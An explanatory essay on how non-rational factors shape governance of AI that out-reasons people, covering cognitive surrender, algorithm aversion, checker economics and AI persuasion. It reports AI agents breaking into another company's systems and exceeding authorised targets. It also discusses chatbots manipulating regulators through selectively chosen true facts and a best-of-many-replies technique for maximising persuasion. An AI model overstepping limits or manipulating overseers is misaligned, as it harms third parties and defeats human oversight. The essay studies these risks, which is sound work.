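# How Emotion, Bias, Persuasion and Collective Choice Affect the Governance of AI That Reasons Better Than People

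## Non-rational factors and the problem of governing a better reasoner

Governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding how people may build and use AI systems, and enforcing those decisions. Legislators, regulators, courts, company boards and voters all take part. Their usual tools, such as licences, inspections and liability for harm, come from fields in which a trained inspector could follow what a product did and why. Inspectors cannot count on being able to do this with an AI system that reasons better than they do.

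People decide such matters partly by trust, feeling, habit, loyalty and what their neighbours do. These are non-rational factors, meaning influences on belief or choice that do not depend on weighing evidence and reasons. They may leave a society unable to govern an AI that reasons better than people, or protect the society from that AI.

### Rational, non-rational and irrational

Philosophers use the word "rational" both for beliefs that fit the evidence and for choices that serve the chooser's ends. A person can be rational in the first sense but not the second, as when a smoker reasons soundly that he should quit and then lights another cigarette.

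A non-rational influence can lead to a decision that is not irrational. Suppose a minister refuses to license an AI system because the company's chief executive seemed untrustworthy over dinner. Her unease is non-rational because it did not come from weighing the test results, but it may well have led her to the right decision. Her colleague accepts that the tests show the system to be dangerous and wants above all to avoid harm, but licenses it anyway because he has already announced the launch. He is irrational because, by his own beliefs, his choice works against what he most wants.

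### Shortcuts, and whether they are mistakes

Economists long worked with an ideal decision-maker who has complete information, foresees the consequences of every option and computes the best one. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed replacing this figure with one who has limited knowledge and computing power, an approach he called bounded rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. He used chess as an example. Finding the best move by exhaustive calculation would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet some people play chess well. Simon suggested that people often satisfice, which means they look through the options only until one meets a threshold they have set.

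From the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman collected cases in which such shortcuts, called heuristics, go wrong. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a full calculation, and a bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard. In one of their best-known problems, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that he gets the colour right 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was Blue?

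In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and he would mistakenly call 17 of those Blue. So he would say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, which gives a probability of about 41%. Most people answer 80% because they attend to the witness and ignore how rare Blue cabs are.

People neglect background frequencies partly because of how experimenters present the problems. In a related task, people guess from a short description whether someone is a lawyer or an engineer. The neglect disappeared when the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues let people draw the descriptions blindly from an urn, so that they could see that the sampling was random.

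Kahneman later explained heuristics with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. He put heuristics in System 1. Gigerenzer rejects the division because people can use the same heuristic intuitively or deliberately. A baseball player catches a fly ball by adjusting his running speed, without thinking, so that his angle of gaze stays constant. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River deliberately used the same rule to work out that they could not reach a runway.

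Gigerenzer's larger reply is that a simple rule can beat a careful calculation. For example, someone judging which of two cities is bigger could use a rule called take-the-best. She checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city has a top-division football team, then stops at the first clue that separates the two cities and ignores the rest. On many data sets, this rule predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from. This is because a flexible method fitted to a small sample also fits the accidents of that sample. A crude rule has a built-in bias, but its predictions vary less from sample to sample, so it can be more accurate overall.

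One weakness of these contests is that take-the-best needs somebody to have ranked the clues already, which is much of the work. Another, noted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the first contests left out standard machine-learning methods, which did just as well. The idea of ecological rationality survives these objections. It is the idea that a way of deciding is good or bad relative to an environment, much as a bird that picks insects off leaves does well only where the insects sit on leaves. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* draws the strong conclusion that in many circumstances rationality requires people to use fast and frugal heuristics.

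There are two ways to describe the same behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists Simon and Gigerenzer among those who change the standard of rationality to suit limited minds, and Tversky and Kahneman among those who keep the standard and find that people fall short of it. The choice matters a good deal for anyone worried about AI. On Gigerenzer's account, one has to ask where a shortcut works, and people have had very little time to learn how well shortcuts they picked up from dealing with other people work with machines.

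### What "better at reasoning" covers at the end of 2026

The claim that AI reasons better than people holds best for hard problems with definite answers, though no system reasons better than people at everything. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model of that name a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists days. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It is the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, according to ARC Prize Foundation results that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model got that score with supporting software adapted to its provider, and it scored 70.3% with the standard software. People can also solve these puzzles, so a perfect score shows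 that the model has caught up with people, not that it reasons better.

Systems still fall short in long, loosely specified professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on tasks from chip design, law, finance, biology and other fields, and at the start of November the best model scored 12%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since beaten that score, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). It is still inconsistent. On a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks half done, Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, though OpenAI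 believes that some of them missed late improvements. Thezvi found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted.

This unevenness makes an overseer's job harder because success or failure at one task is weak evidence of how a system will behave in another. A system may excel at mathematics but mishandle a vague instruction, or make mistakes in a spreadsheet and still pose a risk to its operators.

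### The five tasks of governing

If an AI system given a hard assignment steps outside the limits its operator set, somebody first has to notice. OpenAI faced such a case in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test for the behaviour.

Next, somebody has to judge how serious the problem is. OpenAI reports that on that test an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Whether 48% is an emergency or a laboratory curiosity depends on how often such conditions arise outside the laboratory and how much damage would follow.

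The third task is to agree on a response, when each company and government involved would prefer that others bear the burden. Carrying it out then falls to people far from the negotiation, such as an engineer who has to shut down a profitable service, or a clerk who has the power to overrule a machine's recommendation but has never used it. The last task is to keep to the response two years later, when the scare has faded and a competitor is making large profits.

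A society can do four of these well and still fail. The same non-rational factor can also help with one and hinder another. Fear can help people notice a danger but then distort their estimate of it. Group loyalty can block an agreement, but it can also hold people to one they have already made.

### The argument that societies may fail

The pessimistic argument has four premises.

1. People who oversee a better reasoner must decide without checking all of its reasoning.
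2. Where people cannot check, they rely on trust, feeling, rules of thumb and group loyalty.
3. These responses err systematically, and others can influence them, AI systems included.
4. Institutions do not reliably cancel the errors.

If all four premises hold, a society may fail to govern such systems even when it wants to and has the technical means. The premises show how this failure could happen, but its likelihood depends on how large the errors are and how much institutions reduce them.

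How fully overseers can check an AI's work depends on the subject. A computer program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever the prover, but no program can do that for a forecast of how a new tax will affect employment. The volume of work also makes checking harder. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026. This measures use, not trust, but somebody must either check each additional answer or take it on faith. Claims about safety are also hard to check. A legislator who reads that GPT-6 Astra never overstepped its target cannot easily rerun the test, and has to decide how far to believe the company that built both the test and the model. She could have a second AI system do the checking, but she would then need grounds for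 trusting that system.

There is good evidence that people respond to who or what is speaking as well as to what it does. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both do better if neither cheats. Participants played repeated rounds against a human or a bot, and the experimenters told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to others. Bots drew out more cooperation than humans did, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that they were facing bots, so the label alone changed how people played.

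Organisations can also push people in the opposite direction, towards obedience. In 2017 a software algorithm chose which passenger United Airlines would remove from an overbooked flight. No member of staff questioned or departed from the choice, and the passenger suffered a concussion and lost a tooth. Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021), who discuss the case in *Socio‑cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, suggest that staff credited the system with an unbiased rationality it did not have. They also concede that nobody knows how much of the blame belongs to the airline's rigid hierarchy. Either way, the software reasoned no better than the crew, and it had authority because the company's procedures gave it authority. Yasseri and colleagues describe the same pattern, tracing the authority of machine outputs to delegation and organisational rules.

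Errors of this sort often lean in one direction, which makes them more harmful than random errors would be. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those who read the options in terms of lives saved, 72% took the certain option, but of those who read the same options in terms of deaths, 78% took the gamble. Whoever writes the summary can therefore sway the decision without saying anything false, and officials increasingly have the option of letting an AI system write it. Experiments are needed to find out how far such systems can shift opinion in practice.

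Laakasuo and colleagues add an evolutionary reason to expect trouble, which is that human intuition sorts the world into agents and objects and evolved long before anything had features of both. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. It predicts that people will be confused about AI, but not in which direction they will err.

Committees, elections and courts might still correct what individuals get wrong. But averaging people's judgments reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each member of a panel underestimates a risk by the same 10 percentage points and also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. One member's expected squared error is 10² + 20² = 500, which corresponds to a typical error of about 22 points. Averaging the estimates of 100 members divides the random part of the squared error by 100, so the total falls to 100 + 4 = 104,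 or a typical error of about 10 points. Adding another thousand members hardly helps, because the shared error of 10 points remains. If all the members read the same AI-written briefing, their shared error may be larger.

Real institutions hear opposing sides, employ specialists and allow appeals as well as averaging their members' judgments, so the premise claims only that they are unreliable. They can also entrench a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that once a group punishes people for departing from a practice, and the punishment is worse than complying, the practice will persist whether or not it benefits the group. For example, if an office disciplines staff for overruling the software but never for obeying it, they will obey it even when it is wrong.

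### The rival view: stubbornness as a defence

The discussion so far has treated non-rational responses as the weak point. The rival view is that trust, suspicion and stubbornness protect people from arguments they cannot assess.

The cab problem shows why it can be reasonable to resist a convincing argument from a better reasoner. A witness who is right 80% of the time raises the probability that the cab was Blue from 15% to 41%. If the witness would say "Blue" whatever he had seen, the probability should stay at 15%. A reasoner that can argue convincingly for either side of a question is like this second witness, at least to a listener who cannot see its motives or find the flaw in its argument. If she has no reply to the argument and still doesn't change her mind, she has responded correctly to the evidence, even if the only reason she can give is that the argument seemed fishy.

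Good's principle, a result in decision theory, holds that a person deciding alone can never expect to lose by looking at free information first. The principle fails once other parties with their own interests are involved. In a used-car market where only sellers know the quality of the cars, buyers offer an average price, owners of good cars withdraw, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen. Because one party's knowledge can leave everyone worse off, plentiful and easily obtained advice from a party with a stake in the decision is not necessarily beneficial.

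Limits on reasoning can even help people cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, two perfect reasoners work backwards from the last round and cheat in every one, whereas players with limited memory can sustain cooperation. Anger may help in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers of 30% or less, which looks foolish in a single anonymous game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a simple rule giving the wrong result. A defender of the rival view would answer that a population known to reject insulting offers is hard for a cleverer bargainer to exploit.

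This defence has a drawback, because someone who ignores every argument she cannot check will also ignore sound ones, including warnings. The players who cooperated less when they learned that their partner was a bot gave up the gains of cooperating with it. Suspicion also protects people only if it is hard to dispel. Among humans, a calm manner, a fluent explanation and a long acquaintance carry some information about whom to trust, because faking them takes effort. An AI system can produce a calm manner and fluent explanations with almost no effort and, given enough conversations, something close to a long acquaintance.

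## When people defer to a better reasoner and when they refuse

Distrusting a better reasoner protects people only if they distrust mainly its bad advice. In more than a decade of studies, psychologists have found that people both reject good advice from machines and accept bad advice.

Researchers use five terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a safety inspector gets an AI system's risk score for every factory she visits. If she goes by a colleague's hunch even though the scores have proved more accurate, she shows algorithm aversion. If she gives an estimate more weight because it came from a machine rather than a colleague, she shows algorithm appreciation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with little scrutiny, even when it conflicts with what one knows. She shows it if she notices a corroded valve but passes the factory because the software raised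 no alarm.

Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender differ in how much thinking a person hands over. A factory inspector who offloads gives the machine a defined task, such as calculating the pressure in a tank, and decides for herself what the result means. In surrender, she asks the system whether the factory is safe and adopts its answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. Surrender is hard to measure because an inspector who surrenders signs the same form as one who checked the system's reasoning and agreed with it.

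### Early experiments on aversion and appreciation

Statistical algorithms generally forecast better than people do, yet forecasters often choose a person over an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants in their experiments chose whether their pay would depend on the future predictions of an algorithm or of a human. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

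*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants made estimates about an image and forecast romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. Experiments on advice often ask for an estimate, offer advice and then ask again. The weight of the advice is the fraction of the distance people move toward it, so someone who guesses that a crowd numbers 100, hears "200" and changes her answer to 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

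This preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. The two sets of findings are compatible, since people may trust an unfamiliar algorithm more than a stranger but not more than themselves, and then abandon it after seeing it fail.

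The result for professionals matters for governance because agencies hire specialists as inspectors. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in a field. Experts may have good reason to depart from an algorithm when they have information it lacks, but they don't necessarily do this well. A study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, summarised in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), found that people with private information weigh AI advice naively.

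### When each pattern appears

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants in their meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They argue that people's preferences depend on whether AI seems more capable than a person at a task, and whether the task calls for attention to someone's individual circumstances. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the task didn't seem to need such attention (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so the preference for humans was nearly twice as large.

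MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. If the theory is right, the public should accept an AI that screens tax returns more readily than one that decides asylum claims, even if both are equally accurate. However, the evidence is indirect because, according to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each task for AI's perceived capability and the need for personal attention. The analysis therefore cannot show that changing a person's opinion of AI's capability would change their preference.

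Aversion also seems to be fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion of d = −0.21, which shrank almost to zero in the most recent years. More realistic studies found smaller effects. Resistance remained stronger in transport and public safety than in business, which suggests that regulators will face more of it than retailers. The meta-analysis by Qin and his colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for intangible algorithms, but Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots.

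A preference for AI or for humans does not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants were too distrustful of the AI overall, yet they accepted most of its errors. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and only 39% of the wrong advice. They made the right choice on about 64% of trials, but would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice.

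### Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender". It adds a System 3, reasoning by AI outside the brain, to Kahneman's intuitive System 1 and deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments, with pooled data from 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials.

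Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

Some participants could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked, or not at all. They did not know that its instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It briefly explained each answer, right or wrong.

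| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was accurate | Correct when AI was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all participants | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

For the second and third experiments, the AI columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot on at least two questions. The figures without AI come from one question that every participant answered alone.

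The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 238 of whom had access to the chatbot. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw suggests that people defer partly because AI sounds confident, whereas human experts hedge and sometimes admit ignorance, which prompts listeners to evaluate what they hear.

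In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy whether or not people had AI. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people who had consulted the chatbot told right answers from wrong ones. Frequent users who had an accurate AI and only 30 seconds did better than people who had unlimited time and no AI. An official with a deadline therefore has good reason to consult a system that is usually right.

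In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were judging the answers better, not just rejecting more of them. But frequent users still answered only 40.6% of questions correctly when the AI was faulty, while people with the same rewards who worked alone answered 64.2% correctly. Because Shaw and Nave combined the bonus with the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

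People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of doing so by about 3.5. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also less likely to follow them, across all three experiments.

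Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, found a similar link with trust in a survey of 299 science and engineering students. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework, and prior experience with AI did not protect them. These are self-reports, and the link may exist because students who dislike effortful thinking use AI more.

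It is less clear that Shaw and Nave's participants gave up their own reasoning. When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer in 73.2% of trials, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. Some of those participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Others would have made the same mistake alone, because the AI's wrong answer was the intuitive one. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% in the first experiment is a better measure of the damage. Faulty AI led people to miss about three in ten of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

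Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is not necessarily foolish. Participants did not know that the experimenters had rigged the chatbot, and those with good past experience of chatbots had reason to trust it.

### From trick questions to public decisions

Participants in these experiments answer trick questions that have one right answer, and they lose at most a small bonus for getting one wrong. A minister deciding whether to license an AI system has no established right answer to find, and she has advisers, lawyers and political opponents who may look for her mistakes. Shaw and Nave warn that their results may not generalise beyond the laboratory or to other kinds of reasoning.

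Still, people can check the price of the ball with one addition. If they skip a check that takes a few seconds, they have a stronger motive to skip one that takes three weeks and a specialist. Officials have more at stake, which should make them more careful, but the third experiment suggests that rewards reduce the problem without removing it.

In the puzzles, the AI's wrong answers also matched the participant's own first intuition, so they did not seem suspicious. In public decisions, an AI system's advice will often clash with what an official feels or what her voters believe, and she may then examine it closely or reject it. The experiments are therefore most informative about advice that already sounds right. They also did not test systems that try to persuade people.

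Immediate feedback is rare in government. A regulator who approves the control software for a power station may wait ten years to learn whether the decision was sound. An agency could partly make up for this by training staff on past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the AI was wrong.

Public decisions also depend on officials being willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial incentive to be accurate. An official who would have asked for another month of tests may approve a system because an AI gave an answer.

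### When an imperfect checker is worth having

Suppose an AI system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A human checker catches 2 of its 5 errors, but on average she also wrongly overrules 4.75 of its 95 correct answers. Accuracy falls to 95 − 4.75 + 2 = 92.25%. If all errors are equally serious, her checking makes the results worse.

The checker prevents 2 missed errors but makes 4.75 wrong overrides, so she is worth having if a missed error does more than 4.75 ÷ 2, or about 2.4, times as much harm as a wrong override. If the system screens cargo for explosives, a wrong override means opening a harmless crate, while a missed error could kill people. In that case, the checker is well worth her salary even though she makes the screening less accurate.

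The break-even ratio depends on how often the system errs. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *f* the share of correct answers that the checker overrules, and *c* the share of errors that she catches. Checking is worthwhile when the harm from a missed error, divided by the harm from a wrong override, exceeds *f*(1 − *p*) / *cp*. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, the same checker wrongly overrules about 50 correct answers in those cases and catches an average of 0.4 errors, so the ratio rises to about 125. As the system improves, its errors must therefore be more harmful, relative to wrong overrides, to justify checking.

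The table below applies the formula to override rates from the experiments, on the assumption that the AI is right 95% of the time.

| Checker | Correct answers overruled | Wrong answers overruled | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Shaw and Nave, no bonus or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 11.8 |
| Shaw and Nave, bonus and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 3.5 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 27.7% | 38.8% | 13.6 |

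These figures are a rough guide. The AIs in the trials were wrong a quarter or half of the time, and participants might check less carefully for errors that occur once in a thousand cases. Some participants also replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer. Both problems would make the real ratios higher.

The calculation also assumes that the checker catches serious errors as often as trivial ones. She may catch arithmetic slips but miss a dangerous flaw in an argument she cannot follow. In that case, a catch rate of 40% greatly overstates the protection she provides, and her signature may reassure people who would otherwise have taken precautions. If many agencies use the same system, the flaw may get past all their checkers at once.

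An agency can also reduce the harm done by a wrong override. Suppose the checker cannot reverse the system's answer but can pause the decision and send it to a second reviewer, who gets it right. If a needless pause does a tenth as much harm as a needless reversal, checking is worthwhile even when a missed error does only a quarter as much harm as a needless reversal. This is a reason to let overseers delay decisions when delay does little harm, particularly where the system is reliable but its failures could be disastrous.

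Checkers may also lose the skills they need. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors became worse at diagnosing without AI after repeatedly deferring to it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that people retained less mathematical knowledge when they used generative AI to study, and that calculators and search engines did not cause this decline. It attributes the difference to surrender, because students can let a chatbot do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. This explanation is an interpretation, but it gives agencies a reason to make inspectors do some cases without AI.

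### Prompts that make people think first

Checkers need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they only become warier of all answers, they will overrule more right ones as well as more wrong ones.

Explanations from the AI often fail to help people judge when to rely on it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) review research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and sometimes relied on the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants responded appropriately on 61.8% of trials when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and on 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of input. They improved because they accepted more of the AI's advice in general, which helps when the AI is usually right, but they became no better at spotting its errors.

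A more promising approach is the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. Ghosh and colleagues describe how Buçinca and her co-authors asked people to consider explicitly why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance significantly more than standard explanations did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome.

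Ghosh and colleagues tested such prompts with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the exercises appeared ineffective or even harmful.

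Participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so an agency that chose prompts by asking its staff might choose the wrong one. Writing tasks are also very different from licensing decisions. An inspector who answers the same three questions hundreds of times may start filling in answers without thinking about them.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that warning and endorsement cues helped people adjust AI forecasts for outliers, according to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*. To provide these cues, a person or another system must know which cases are outliers.

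*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people who would otherwise reject an imperfect algorithm's forecasts are more willing to use them if they can modify them slightly. An agency could use this to help experienced staff accept a better forecasting tool. A company could also give a regulator's officials a few harmless settings to adjust, so that they feel in control of a system they have never properly examined.

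### Expertise and the right to decide

Superior knowledge does not automatically give anyone legitimate authority, so an AI that is right more often than its human checker should not get to decide for that reason alone. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but she may not control what he eats. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the distinction between expertise and authority to AI and notes that it does not depend on doubting the expert's knowledge.

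In the cargo example, tests can establish how many errors the system makes and how many the checker catches, but not how much delay to harmless cargo is worth accepting to prevent one explosion. The shipping company and the people who live beside the port will answer that question differently, and reasoning better than all of them does not give the system the right to decide it.

People who would give capable systems authority have a strong reply, which is that bad public decisions harm people other than those who make them. If an AI system would send ambulances where they save more lives, a council that insists on its own worse plan lets more patients die. The philosopher Jason Brennan similarly argues that voters' incompetence can justify restricting political participation. Under Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which Rost discusses, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people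 do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning so long as they can judge its record. Democracies already accept some rule by experts, since they let central banks and constitutional courts make important decisions without a vote.

I think this reply succeeds for ambulances, because a city handles thousands of calls a year and anyone can count the deaths.

It is much weaker for rare disasters. A system that fails once in 100 decisions still has about a 5% chance of making 300 without a failure. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million decisions, a system would have to make about three million without a failure. Raz limits his principle to cases where people can independently evaluate the authority's performance.

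The comparison with central banks has a similar limit. Legislatures can delegate to a central bank because they can monitor its work and take the power back. Rost argues that this arrangement fails when the agent understands its overseers far better than they understand it. He also draws on Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree under any power they cannot effectively contest, however kindly it is used. A council that let an AI dispatch ambulances could meet this objection by publishing the results, deciding for itself how to weigh one district's delays against another's, and keeping a staffed dispatch room that could take over the same day.

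## How AI systems persuade people, and what limits it

Unlike cognitive surrender, in which a person asks an AI system a question and adopts its answer, persuasion starts with a conclusion that the system's operator wants people to reach. In text conversations with strangers, AI systems now change more minds than expert human persuaders do. But most of the change fades within months, and few people will argue about politics with a chatbot unless they are paid to.

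### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action by communication, without force or payment. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, and coercion uses force or threats. Suppose a company wants a regulator to license its AI system. It persuades her if it shows her sound test results and she finds them convincing. It manipulates her if it invents a deadline so that she has no time to think, and it coerces her if it threatens to publish her medical records.

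*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that persuasion itself is a legitimate part of democratic life. According to the paper, the danger comes from particular uses, such as foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and the mass spread of misinformation.

A case in which nobody lies is harder to classify. Suppose outside laboratories have run 40 tests of the company's system, and 30 tests found a serious fault. The company's chatbot accurately describes the 10 clean tests, adds 50 other true facts about the system, and never mentions the 30 failures. The regulator has one afternoon and no way to check. She reasons carefully from what she has and concludes that the system is safe.

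I would call this manipulation, even though she used her reasoning throughout, because the chatbot's method works only on people who assume, as she did, that the facts are a fair sample. A useful test is whether the chatbot would still influence her if she knew how it had chosen its facts. If she knew that it would mention only clean tests, she would learn from its ten examples only that there were at least ten clean tests, out of a total that might be 12 or 400.

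A barrister also picks the facts that favour her client, but the judge knows this, and another barrister presents the rest. The same speech can therefore be persuasion in a courtroom and manipulation when it comes from a chatbot that looks like a neutral assistant. The test also counts some ordinary behaviour as manipulation, such as a friend praising a restaurant without mentioning the slow service, so manipulation is partly a matter of degree. The regulator isn't safe even if she knows that the chatbot selects its facts, because she still can't tell what it left out.

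An AI system trained to choose the reply most likely to change a listener's mind may learn to use misleading facts, even if nobody intended it to deceive people.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment using GPT-3, an early language model. The 1,192 participants rated how true headlines or trivia statements were, saw an AI verdict and could then revise their ratings. About half the verdicts were wrong, and some of the explanations used true statements to defend a wrong verdict. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than wrong verdicts without explanations. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection were not reliably harder to mislead.

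People found explanations less credible when the verdict did not follow from them. That protects people against bad logic, but it would not have helped the regulator. Her conclusion followed well enough from the facts she had. The problem was how the chatbot had selected those facts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their view, and then rated it again. The models had an average effect of 9.4 points, measured as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

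Two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than when participants read a 200-word message from the same model.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in initial training added about 1.6 points. An earlier experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that written messages also gain less and less persuasiveness as models grow.

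Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict how much each reply would shift a listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older release of GPT-4o, so people without a large company's resources could build a strong persuader. Well-known commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same technique.

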